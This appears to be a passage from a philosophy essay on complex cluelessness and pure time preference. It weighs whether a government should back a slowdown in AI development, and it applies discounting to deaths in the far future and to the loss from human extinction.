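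This is a better argument than Moore's for the claim that effects fade, because it allows an act to change the actual course of history enormously. But it depends on genuine chance being common and on an act's later effects having no systematic tendency. Even a very small change in the probability of a great war may still matter to a utilitarian. To leave it out, she needs to show that the change is negligible, or that she has no idea whether it is an increase or a decrease.

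### Effects with a known direction

Suppose the visitor learns that each of the seven million coins has a 50.01% chance of landing heads. Every other prisoner is then very slightly more likely to live if she chooses life, which adds 1,400 lives to the expected benefit of that choice. If the coins are equally biased towards tails, choosing death saves 1,399 more lives in expectation, even though it certainly kills Smith. The visitor could leave the other prisoners out of her decision only because she had no reason to think that her choice would help rather than harm them.

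We therefore cannot use cancelling in expectation to justify ignoring a remote effect whose direction is known, however late or improbable it is. Greaves's definition of "foreseeable" effects explicitly includes effects that are extremely unlikely whatever we do, provided that our choice changes their probability in a definite way.

Extinction can be an effect of this sort. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the earth and killing everyone, and a space agency can deflect it. Launching the mission will delay some people's journeys and so change who is born for the rest of history. Someone born as a result might start a nuclear war, but it is just as likely that someone who would have been born otherwise would have started one. These possibilities cancel out, but the chance of an impact does not, because it is not equally plausible that leaving the asteroid alone would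 save humanity from extinction.

Cowen uses a similar argument about a terrorist who plans to explode a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Stopping him might lead to the birth of another Hitler, but so might failing to stop him. We do know that the bomb would kill millions of people and make further attacks, and even a general collapse, more likely. Cowen then considers an attack that would devastate the entire world, and holds that at some point the harm is so great that uncertainty about the long run cannot make us indifferent to it.

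Cowen concludes that consequentialists should pay special attention to very good and very bad events, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and that uncertainty may make small benefits less important. The second conclusion does not follow if we go by expected value, since Smith's life counts as much among seven million prisoners as it does with Jones alone. Small benefits may just lose when they compete with large ones. Cowen is more cautious about how to achieve large goals. If the best available political view has a 2% chance of being right and each rival has a 1.5% chance, he says, people should still act on the best view but should not be arrogant about it.

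Knowing the direction of an effect may also not be enough when acting on it means giving up other benefits. The planners in Cowen's windstorm case lose nothing by choosing beach A, so the slightest advantage is enough to justify the choice. An asteroid mission uses money that could save lives now, so the size of its benefit matters too. We also need to know whether a measure's net effect is good or bad. If it reduces the risk of extinction in one way but increases it in another, we have reasons both for and against it, and we cannot assume that the two effects cancel. Greaves calls this situation complex cluelessness.

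## Slowing AI development: foreseeable effects that point both ways

Suppose the leading AI companies propose to slow down, so that AI systems better than people at almost everything arrive in fifteen years instead of ten. A government has to decide whether to support the proposal, and its officials want to do what is best for everyone who will ever live. They can list the main effects of a slowdown, but some would make human extinction less likely and others more likely.

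### Reasons on each side

The main reason for a slowdown is that researchers would have five more years to learn how to give such systems the intended goals and correct them if something goes wrong. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, mention another possible benefit. The risk from AI may depend on the values of the governments and companies that are dominant when it arrives, and those values may improve over time, which would make a later arrival safer.

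If the companies that agree to slow down are the careful ones and their rivals carry on, a company that takes fewer precautions could be the first to build the most powerful systems. A slowdown would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, before advanced AI could help to prevent them. Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a similar argument about economic growth. He thinks that the risk of extinction is high now but will later fall to almost nothing, and that faster growth would get us through this "time of perils" sooner. Greaves and Tarsney reply that he considers only one factor, and that it is unclear whether faster growth would reduce or increase the risk overall.

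Slower progress in AI would also delay medical advances, and some people would die who would otherwise have lived. These deaths would occur whether the slowdown raised or lowered the risk of extinction, and an impartial government has to count them too.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves defines complex cluelessness by three conditions: we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically and substantially better unforeseeable consequences than another, we have some reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other. The effects of a slowdown count as unforeseeable under Greaves's definition, even though the officials can list them, because the officials have no clear overall reason to think that a slowdown makes extinction more likely or less likely.

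The cancelling argument worked for the old lady crossing the road because each story of disaster had an equally plausible counterpart, but the reasons for and against slowing AI development have no such counterparts. It is plausible that slowing down would give safety researchers more time, but not that carrying on at full speed would. The reasons against a slowdown concern competition between companies and the danger of war, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were exactly as strong as the reasons for it. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its negation equal probabilities just because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive.

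Even if a slowdown were equally likely to help or harm, the effects would cancel only if the possible benefit and harm were the same size. For example, if a slowdown has an even chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and an even chance of raising it by half a point, it lowers the risk by a quarter of a point on average.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than she believes.

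### A range of probabilities

If the evidence does not support any particular probability, a person may have imprecise credences, using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen discusses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is one-third, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two-thirds.

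Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. The same people would rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be less than one-third and the second requires it to be more.

Philosophers represent imprecise credences by a set of probability functions, each of which gives a precise probability to every possibility. Ignorance alone does not always justify using more than one function. In an example from James Joyce that Mogensen repeats, someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. We know nothing about the drawn coin's bias, but the probability of each side is exactly one-half. The untraceable effects of helping the old lady are like this coin, but the effects of slowing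 AI development are not.

Suppose that the risk of extinction without a slowdown is 10% and the officials can estimate each effect of a slowdown only as a range. The figures are invented.

| Effect of a slowdown | Change in the risk of extinction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More time for safety work | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Leadership passing to less careful developers | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Longer exposure to other catastrophes | 0 to +0.1 |
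| Total | −1.0 to +0.5 |

Any combination of values within these ranges is compatible with the evidence, so the risk with a slowdown is between 9% and 10.5%. Suppose again that extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives. Lowering the risk by 1 percentage point then saves a billion lives in expectation, and raising it by half a point loses 500 million. Suppose also that 10 million people die because of the delay to medicine. The slowdown is then better by 990 million lives at one end of the range and worse by 510 million at the other, so neither option is better on every probability function.

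If the two options were otherwise exactly equal, the 10 million deaths from delayed medicine would settle the matter, just as the dog's broken leg would settle where to land on D-Day. Here the options are not otherwise equal, so the deaths only raise the reduction in risk that the slowdown needs to break even, from zero to 0.01 points. Doubling the number of deaths would raise it to 0.02.

### Choosing without a single expected value

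A utilitarian who maximises expected value needs a further rule when she has a set of probability functions that give the same act different expected values. Mogensen defends the maximality rule, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Neither supporting the slowdown nor opposing it has a higher expected value on every function, so the rule permits the government to do either.

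Greaves considers this rule but thinks it misses what is troubling about cluelessness. It treats the officials like Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options, when most of us would happily pick either. She also considers a stricter rule that permits an act only if no alternative is better on any function, which would make both supporting and opposing the slowdown wrong. The account she finds most promising is that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. The officials want to do what is permissible, but there is no settled fact about what that is.

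Another rule, Γ-maximin, avoids indecision by comparing the worst expected value of each option. The highest risk is 10.5% with a slowdown and 10% without one, so under this rule the government should oppose the slowdown. But this result depends on the assumption that the risk without a slowdown is exactly 10%. Suppose instead that it is 12% on the function where a slowdown lowers it by 1 point, and 8% on the function where a slowdown raises it by half a point. The highest risk is now 11% with a slowdown and 12% without one, so the government should support it, even though the range of possible changes is the same. Mogensen objects to the rule because rationality cannot require us always to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

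The maximality rule has its own difficulty, which Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Someone will offer you two bets, one right after the other. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses you $10 if it is true, while the second pays $15 if it is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if your probability for the claim ranges from 30% to 70%, each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in that range, so the maximality rule lets you turn down both. Similarly, a government might slow AI down for two years and then subsidise it to catch up. The rule might permit each decision, although together they achieve nothing and cost a lot.

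### Mogensen's two charities

The main case in Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Mogensen argued that a donor who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone equally, need not prefer the malaria charity.

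Mogensen first argues that almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts lies in the far future. Even a tiny change in the probability of extinction would outweigh the benefit to one child, and both gifts presumably change it slightly. But the evidence does not show in which direction. Saving children might make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about the size of this response. A larger population puts more strain on the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable person's set of probability functions should include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Under the maximality rule, that person may then give to either charity.

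Mogensen admits he cannot prove that the set should be so wide. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a range the evidence requires, so he relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is very weak. Someone who does not share this intuition can accept imprecise credences and the maximality rule and still prefer to save the child.

He suspects that the same problem affects work to reduce the risk of extinction, including the risk from AI. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim, and the results would take far too long for anyone to observe. He therefore doubts that a donor who follows the maximality rule will be obliged to support it. But he claims only that we cannot dismiss the rule. He is inclined to accept the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, but he cannot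 find a decision theory that supports these recommendations without understating how uncertain we are.

### Unawareness

The officials' table includes only the effects they have thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter. Our descriptions of the others are often too vague to evaluate. "Humanity keeps control of AI", for example, could describe either a flourishing democracy or a permanent dictatorship.

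DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026) sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank the first act above the second, below it or equal to it.
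3. Our understanding of any two acts is in fact that vague.

It follows that concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other, so it gives the government no reason to support or oppose a slowdown. DiGiovanni holds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

As evidence for the third premise, he points out that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what to do. An official who had never heard that an AI system might pursue unintended goals would see almost no reason for a slowdown, and learning this could change her mind. There may be other equally important facts that nobody has thought of yet.

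The natural reply is that unknown considerations are as likely to favour a slowdown as to count against it, so they cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration changes what we should expect of those we have not discovered, which breaks the symmetry. This objection is not strong by itself, because someone about to toss a coin knows that seeing the result will end the symmetry between heads and tails, but she should still give each a probability of one-half beforehand. His better argument is that we already have some evidence about what we are missing, for instance about biases in which hypotheses occur to us, and that this evidence points in several directions. If that is right, unknown considerations are a case of complex cluelessness.

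The third premise is very strong, since it covers every pair of acts. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay for a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks where to draw the line between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems on which we have to suspend judgment. DiGiovanni answers that we should suspend judgment when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable, but it has to be applied case by case. It is much more plausible that slowing AI development fails the test than that deflecting an asteroid does.

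Another competition essay, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular acts instead of estimating total welfare. For the slowdown, this produces the same list as before, and the officials still have to weigh it. If they leave out effects they cannot estimate, their conclusion depends on which ones they omit. If they omit every effect on extinction, only the delay to medicine remains, and they should oppose the slowdown. If they omit only the effect on who leads the industry, they should support it. DiGiovanni argues more generally that any way of grouping the effects to be set aside seems arbitrary.

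### Settling on a best estimate

An official may reply that she has to decide anyway, so she should estimate the effects as well as she can and choose the option with the higher expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response to complex cluelessness and allows that it may be correct. Mogensen calls it the naive response, because he thinks a precise number hides how little we know. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, contrasts these two attitudes and, according to DiGiovanni's summary, holds that people like us make better decisions by settling on precise estimates than by using ranges.

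If the official's best estimate is that a slowdown would lower the risk by a quarter of a point, it saves 250 million lives in expectation, or 240 million after subtracting the deaths from delayed medicine, so she should support it. A colleague with the same evidence might estimate that it would raise the risk by a tenth of a point, and he should oppose it. On this view neither has made a mistake. Each has clear guidance, but it depends on which of the estimates compatible with the evidence they chose.

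DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give us a reason to choose one option over another. He also thinks that the claim about better decisions is circular, because we need a precise probability distribution to say which decisions are better on average. Lewis has another argument that avoids this problem. He argues that people who forecast geopolitical events do better than chance even on hard questions, so we should trust similar guesses about which acts do more good. DiGiovanni replies that forecasters learn from seeing how events turn out, whereas nobody can check a guess about an act's total consequences.

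Each of them is partly right about the slowdown. Forecasters could predict whether rival companies would slow down too, and would learn within a few years how accurate they had been. Their record on such questions is a reason to trust a fairly narrow range for that part of the table. They have no comparable record on how much five more years of safety research would reduce the risk of extinction, which is the largest and least certain item in the table.

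Greaves also points out that complex cluelessness is common in everyday life. A government deciding whether to go to war, or to raise taxes to pay for better schools, has serious reasons on both sides and no standard way of weighing them. So does a person deciding whether to take a job or give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much anguish, and Greaves thinks that someone paralysed by all of them would have a psychological problem. She therefore leaves open whether the special discomfort many people feel about large charitable gifts is also irrational, or whether her three conditions have failed to identify its source.

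### Better options and more information

The officials may also be able to find a third option. Suppose that every company capable of building advanced AI joined the agreement, so that leadership could not pass to less careful developers. The second row of the table would no longer apply, and the total change in risk would be between −1.2 and −0.1 points. This universal agreement is better than carrying on at full speed on every probability function, even after subtracting the 10 million deaths from delayed medicine. It is also better on every function than the original slowdown, which has the same effects plus a harmful one. The maximality rule permitted the government to choose either of the original options, but it permits neither once the universal agreement is available.

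This does not show that the government should try to negotiate such an agreement. The attempt might fail and leave only the careful companies slowing down, or the agreement might need an enforcement body so powerful that it would itself be a danger. These are further reasons against trying, and if they are serious enough, the total will again range from negative to positive.

Greaves and Tarsney suggest other ways of reducing extinction risk. The direction of their effects seems clearer to them than that of economic growth, though they are less sure how large the effects would be. A better-educated public might demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons. More professional forecasters, and better use of their predictions, might give governments earlier warning of a danger. DiGiovanni doubts that the direction is robust for any option, because he thinks unknown effects could reverse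 it for these too. But his objection to education or forecasting relies on effects that nobody has identified, whereas the case against a slowdown rests on specific mechanisms that anyone can examine.

Gathering more information is the most obvious way to narrow a range of probabilities. If the officials learned that rival companies would probably follow the slowdown, they could lower the second row of the table and might find that the total is negative across the whole range. But this research takes time, and AI development continues at full speed in the meantime, so postponing the decision has the same effects during that period as deciding against a slowdown. A slowdown that the government could easily end would also allow time for research, but it would have the disputed effects from the start. DiGiovanni extends the point to any plan to save resources and leave the decision to better-informed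 successors, since we are no better at predicting the total effects of such a plan than those of acting now.

### Whether extinction is an exception

According to Greaves and Tarsney, most attempts to influence the far future look intractable because an act's effects get harder to predict the further ahead we look. They regard extinction as an exception because it is permanent, like the burning of a poem's last copy, and so has a clear "lock-in" mechanism.

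This makes efforts to prevent extinction less exposed to cluelessness than an attempt to improve the moral values of people in the year 5000. That attempt might fail, or later events might undo it. Preventing extinction carries only the first risk, at least until another catastrophe would have ended humanity anyway. But knowing that extinction is permanent does not help the officials work out which acts might prevent it, or decide whether careful companies should slow down.

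Extinction still matters just as much, because it is a loss of 100 billion lives under every probability function in the officials' set. The functions differ only about how a slowdown would change the probability of extinction. The officials are clueless partly because the loss is so large. If it were less than a billion lives, lowering the risk by 1 percentage point would save fewer than the 10 million people who would die because of delayed medicine. The slowdown would then be worse under every function, and the officials could confidently oppose it.

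No plausible view makes the loss that small. Even on the person-affecting view, which leaves out future births, the loss would include most of the eight billion people now alive if extinction came soon. If we count all eight billion, a slowdown would save an expected 80 million lives at one end of the range and lose an expected 40 million at the other, not including deaths from delayed medicine. Because the range includes both outcomes, the officials would still not know whether to support a slowdown.

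## A death in ten thousand years: discounting well-being for time alone

Suppose a government buries radioactive waste carelessly, and the waste leaks and kills a girl 10,000 years from now. If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is 1% a year, each year of delay divides the weight of her death by 1.01. After 10,000 years the divisor is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁴³, so a death today counts more than 10⁴³ times as much as hers. At this rate, the government ought to prefer the leak to a single death this year even if the leak killed eight billion people.

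This holds even if the girl's death is certain and her life would have been exactly as good as ours. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit (1983) used deaths from escaped radiation as an example of the grave harms we may impose on later people. He was questioning the belief, which he described as widespread, that policymakers may care less about effects of their choices that are further off in time.

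### The case against

Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". His paper nevertheless includes a rate of pure time preference in one section. Beard and Kaczmarek (2024) explain in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he included it because he thought a theory of saving has to take account of the preferences people actually have. He may also have been less sure than he sounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quote an earlier after-dinner talk in which he said that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing".

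The basic argument against pure time preference is that when people live is irrelevant to how much they matter. The philosopher Simon Caney, quoted in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (Mogensen 2019), points out that living later does not make a person less deserving or her needs less pressing. Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Hardly anyone thinks a death matters less because it happens 10,000 kilometres away, and it is hard to see why 10,000 years should be different.

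In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered six arguments for discounting and rejected them all. Several appeal to things that tend to increase with time, such as uncertainty and wealth. He thought we should take account of these directly. Tyler Cowen and Parfit made the same point about probability in 1992. A waste container may be more likely to leak in its ten-thousandth year than in its tenth, so an official who used a constant discount rate to represent uncertainty would treat a rising risk as a falling one. Discounting for growing wealth can also mislead, because some later people may be worse off than we are even if most are richer.

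John Broome, a philosopher and economist, raises a further objection. Julius Caesar's contemporaries lived roughly 2,000 years before the World Wars. At a discount rate of 1% a year, they should have counted one death in Caesar's wars as worse than 400 million deaths in the World Wars. We would say that the World Wars were much worse, and Caesar's contemporaries could have predicted that we would say so. The two groups could disagree without either being mistaken about any fact, because they judge from different dates.

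The economist William Nordhaus, who used a rate of 1.5% in his work on climate change, associated the opposing view with the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero, including among opponents of utilitarianism such as Caney and John Rawls. Economists are more divided. Some take the rate from market prices, one of the two main approaches that Millner and Heal discuss in *Choosing the Future* (2021). These prices reflect how living people trade off consumption at different dates. The girl in the example cannot affect them, so they are weak evidence about how much her death should count.

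### Ranking infinite futures

If the future never ends, a zero discount rate creates a mathematical problem. Imagine one future in which every generation has 1 unit of well-being and another in which every generation has 2. The second is obviously better, but both totals are infinite, so a utilitarian cannot rank the futures by comparing totals. If each generation counts for 1% less than the one before, the totals are 100 and 200. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, mentions this difficulty as one reason to be dissatisfied with a rate of exactly zero.

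Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a maximum possible rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and adding up how far each generation falls short of it. Another method is to compare running totals and prefer the future whose total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This gives the right answer for the two futures above, but in some pairs neither total stays higher. Suppose one future gives every generation 2 units, while the other gives successive generations 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. The running totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 in the first and 3, 3, 7, 7 in the second, and which total is higher continues to alternate forever.

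Two economists proved that treating all generations equally conflicts with other conditions on how to rank infinite futures. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans set out several conditions for ranking endless programmes of consumption. One was that if two programmes have the same first period, their ranking should stay the same when that period is removed and everything after it moves one period earlier. He did not assume impatience, but he proved that any ranking that satisfies all the conditions must favour earlier benefits in at least some cases. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no continuous ranking of all infinite futures can both treat generations equally and count it as an improvement whenever one generation gains and nobody loses. A continuous ranking is, roughly, one that always gives very similar futures similar ranks.

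A simple case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that one generation will receive a unit of well-being and all the others will receive nothing. Equal treatment means that it cannot matter whether the lucky generation is the first or the millionth. But the later it comes, the longer history looks exactly like a history in which nobody receives anything. If two futures must get closer in rank the longer they look the same, the unit's value has to shrink towards zero as we postpone it, so it cannot have the same value at every date. (Diamond's own proof needs a weaker form of continuity than this.)

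The obvious reply is that someone who cares equally about all generations should reject this strong form of continuity, because it in effect assumes the point in dispute, that what happens late enough hardly matters. The difficulty may also never arise in practice. If humanity has even a small constant chance of ending each year, its expected total well-being is finite, as long as well-being per year doesn't grow too fast.

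Even if the mathematics did require some discounting, it would not determine the rate. A rate of one part in a billion a year would make the totals in the first example finite, and at that rate the girl's death keeps 99.999% of its weight. A strict utilitarian could accept a rate this small as a technical device for ranking endless futures, without believing that later people matter less.

### How much the present should sacrifice

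Savings grow, so a community that does not care when it benefits has a strong reason to keep postponing consumption. Beard and Kaczmarek compare such a community to a miser who becomes very rich while living in poverty.

The Ramsey rule shows how strong the reason can be. Suppose that capital always yields a return of r a year and that the population stays the same. On the best plan, the return equals the discount rate, so r = ρ + ηg, and consumption grows at (r − ρ) ÷ η. Capital has to grow at the same rate to sustain this. The share of output that the community should save is therefore

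saving rate = (r − ρ) ÷ (ηr).

If the return is 5%, η is 2 and ρ is zero, people should save half of what they produce. Raising ρ to 1.5% reduces this to 35%. If η is 1 and ρ is zero, the formula gives 100%, so no best plan exists, because it would always be better to consume a little less now and more later.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, gave the best-known version of the objection, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote. In his example, only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation. The infinite total gain would outweigh any finite loss, so almost any sacrifice short of starvation would be justified. Arrow found this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

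A higher value of η could avoid this result without pure time preference. At η = 3 the saving rate falls to 33%, because later, richer people gain less from what we save. But η also applies to people living now. In a reply to Nordhaus, Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor pointed out that at η = 3 it would be worth taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth as much, even if more than 99% were lost in the transfer. The poorer person gains 5³, or 125, times as much from each pound. Few of those who favour a high η for discounting also support redistribution on that scale.

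A better reply is that Arrow's objection concerns how much morality can demand of people, and discounting is a poor way to limit that. Suppose it would cost the government one pound to seal the waste properly. Nobody could call this too great a sacrifice, but at ρ = 1% preventing the girl's death would still not be worth a pound. Conversely, if an investment is productive enough, morality can demand extreme sacrifices even when ρ is positive. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require should state it directly, and can then give later people's well-being full weight up to that limit.

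A strict utilitarian cannot accept such a limit, since she thinks people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being. She can still point out that real societies should save less than the formula suggests, because later governments may waste what we leave them and people forced to save half their income may rebel.

### Partiality between generations

Stern rejected pure time preference, but he described one argument for it as the only ethical one with "some traction". It starts from the common belief that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and later generations are more and more distant relatives. Mogensen calls discounting on this basis "discounting for kinship". It does not imply that later people have a lower moral status. Mogensen says he cares more about his wife than about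 anyone else, but does not think that other people matter less in themselves.

Parfit raised two objections to using this idea to defend a standard discount rate. The first was that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harms. Mogensen disagrees. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child.

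Parfit's second objection was that the discount rate could not stay constant. We owe some concern to everyone and extra concern to our kin. The extra concern may fade over the generations, but our concern for a remote descendant should never fall below our concern for a living stranger. Mogensen accepts this, so his discount rate declines towards zero. One problem with a declining rate is that people in 2200 may reject the plans we make for them, even if they have learned nothing new. He replies that such a reversal would be irrational in a single person, but that different generations have different families and can reasonably disagree.

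At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person's well-being today outweighs that of 1,710 people 500 years from now. Kinship could justify this only if we also cared more about one of our own than about 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers an excessive degree of clan loyalty.

Kinship also gives an individual no reason to discount the well-being of strangers' descendants. Someone in Norway is no more related to a person in Bangladesh today than to one living there in two centuries. Mogensen answers that some decisions belong to humanity as a whole, such as those about climate change, dangerous biotechnology and risks from AI. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Two of the three are their children, one each, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child rather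 than the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, he suggests, all the people now living may together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones, since everyone in the next generation will be a child of someone alive today.

On this view there are no living strangers to compare our descendants with, but Mogensen thinks the limit on discounting remains. We might have discovered humans on another planet, and it is an accident that there are none, so we should not discount our descendants below the weight we would have given those people.

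The argument is therefore a much weaker defence of ignoring the far future than of favouring our children. If we may count people close to us ten times as much as strangers, the girl's death still counts for at least a tenth of a death among us, compared with less than one part in 10⁴³ at a constant discount rate of 1% a year. As Mogensen himself says, the argument also doesn't resolve Arrow's worry. A benefit to endless generations still adds up to an infinite total if each generation counts for a tenth as much.

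A strict utilitarian has to reject even this limited partiality as a claim about which outcomes are best. Like Sidgwick, she can still advise people to care mainly for those closest to them, but that advice gives a government no reason to count a later child's life for less.

### Who can help whom

Beard and Kaczmarek also defend pure time preference, mainly by appealing to the direction of causation. People alive today and people alive in the next century can both help people in that century, but only people alive today can help us. If everyone cared equally about everyone they could affect, later people would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek think we should correct this by caring somewhat more about our contemporaries.

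Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the example of a mining disaster. Injured miners lie trapped in two shafts, A and B, and a narrow tunnel lets people pass from A to B but not back. You are in shaft A and can help only one person. Anyone still able to move can reach the injured in B, but only those in A can reach the injured in A. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should be more concerned about the miners in A, although every life has equal value.

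In a second version, two able miners in shaft C can save one trapped colleague, while 200 able miners in shaft D can save 100. Each trapped miner needs only one rescuer. If you refuse to help in C, only one other person can save the trapped miner. If you refuse in D, 199 others remain, and 99 of them could also refuse without anyone dying. The duty to help therefore seems stronger in C.

Beard and Kaczmarek add that it would be unfair to make present people carry the burden just because they can do so more easily. They compare us to a miner climbing out of a shaft who passes many trapped colleagues. She can help them more easily than people on the surface can, but she can reasonably expect those people to do their share. They suggest that we should make a sacrifice for later people only if the benefit exceeds what the same resources would have grown to at the long-term interest rate. At 3%,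 a sacrifice of 100 units now would have to bring a benefit of more than about 1,920 units in a century.

The miners' example is persuasive because we assume that the able people in shaft B will help. If they will all walk away, it is much less clear why you should favour shaft A. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge the parallel problem of knowing that later people will not help one another, and leave it for future work. They also argue for an equal distribution of care, whereas a utilitarian is concerned with how well people's lives go, and so will ask what difference her help makes. Sealing the leak now achieves little if the girl's contemporaries would find and seal it in time, but the girl's death counts in full if they will have forgotten that the waste is there.

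Two of their other grounds for discounting raise similar issues. They think equality supports giving less weight to later people, who will probably be better off, but they accept that a catastrophe might reverse this. They also suggest that on the person-affecting view, the discount rate should reflect the death rate, about 0.8% a year, instead of the chance of extinction. But nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century, so a constant rate of 0.8% would give too much weight to what happens after that. Someone who holds this view would do better to count present people directly.

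### Policies that may make no difference

Mintz-Woo defends a positive rate that a strict utilitarian can fully accept. He starts from the fact that any economic model leaves out some possibilities, including some in which the policy being assessed no longer matters. If humanity moved to other planets, for example, a sea wall built on Earth would benefit nobody.

He allows the analyst to discount for such an event if it meets two conditions. Its probability must come from outside the model, and once it has happened, the value of what follows must be the same whichever policy we chose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an event will happen before a sea wall brings any benefit. If it does not happen, the outcome is worth 100 units with the wall and 60 without it. If it does, the outcome is worth an unknown amount x either way. The expected values are 0.9 × 100 + 0.1x and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1x,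 so the wall is better by 36 units whatever x is. The analyst can get the same answer by discounting the difference of 40 by 10%, without deciding what human extinction or life on Mars is worth.

The chance that such an event will have occurred rises with time, so the discount grows too. For climate policy, Mintz-Woo tentatively estimates 0.1% a year for extinction from causes other than climate change, 0.01% for leaving Earth, and another 0.01% for people surviving on Earth in ways climate policy does not affect, perhaps under domes. The total is 0.12% a year.

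Parfit objected that a discount rate based on probability misrepresents our moral view, because it suggests that later harms are less important when we only mean that they are less likely. Broome prefers to list each possible outcome with its own probability and value, so that everyone can see what the calculation assumes. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but thinks that a rate is easier to use and does no harm if the modellers know what it stands for. He answers the puzzle about Caesar by pointing out that people in Caesar's time were uncertain whether anything they did would affect the twentieth century, while we have no such uncertainty about the past.

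That answer works only because Mintz-Woo's discount rate is an allowance for uncertainty, the one ground for discounting that Sidgwick accepted. It would not help someone who discounted a certain death merely because it lay in the future.

Under his conditions, an analyst also cannot apply the rate to a policy against extinction, because such a policy is meant to change the probability of extinction, so that probability is no longer set outside the model. The chance of settling other planets does not belong in the rate either. It makes a sea wall less valuable, but it may make human survival more valuable, since people could then live in more places and for longer.

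### What time preference does to extinction

Suppose the population stays constant for ever and each person always has the same well-being per year. If we discount continuously at a rate ρ, a year of life t years from now has weight e^(−ρt). Adding up these weights over an endless future gives the loss from extinction today, which is 1/ρ years of present well-being per head. The share of this loss that falls in the first 40 years is 1 − e^(−40ρ). People now alive have about 40 years left on average, if their ages are evenly spread up to 80.

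If extinction comes T years from now, the loss is e^(−ρT)/ρ. The table shows this loss for four values of ρ, including Nordhaus's 1.5% and the 0.1% that Stern adopted to allow for the possibility of extinction.

| ρ per year | Loss per head if extinction comes today | Share of that loss in the first 40 years | Loss per head if it comes in 30 years | Loss per head if it comes in 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
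| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4% | 970 years | 607 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 33% | 74 years | 8 months |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 45% | 43 years | 13 days |
| 3% | 33 years | 70% | 14 years | 5 minutes |

For a catastrophe expected within a few decades, as many people worried about AI expect, even the highest of these rates leaves a loss of fourteen years of well-being for each of eight billion people, or more than 100 billion years of life. The rate does change when most of the loss falls. At 0.1%, almost all of it consists of lives in later centuries, so the total depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. At 3%, most of it falls within 40 years of the catastrophe, so the total would be nearly the same even if humanity would otherwise have survived for only another century.

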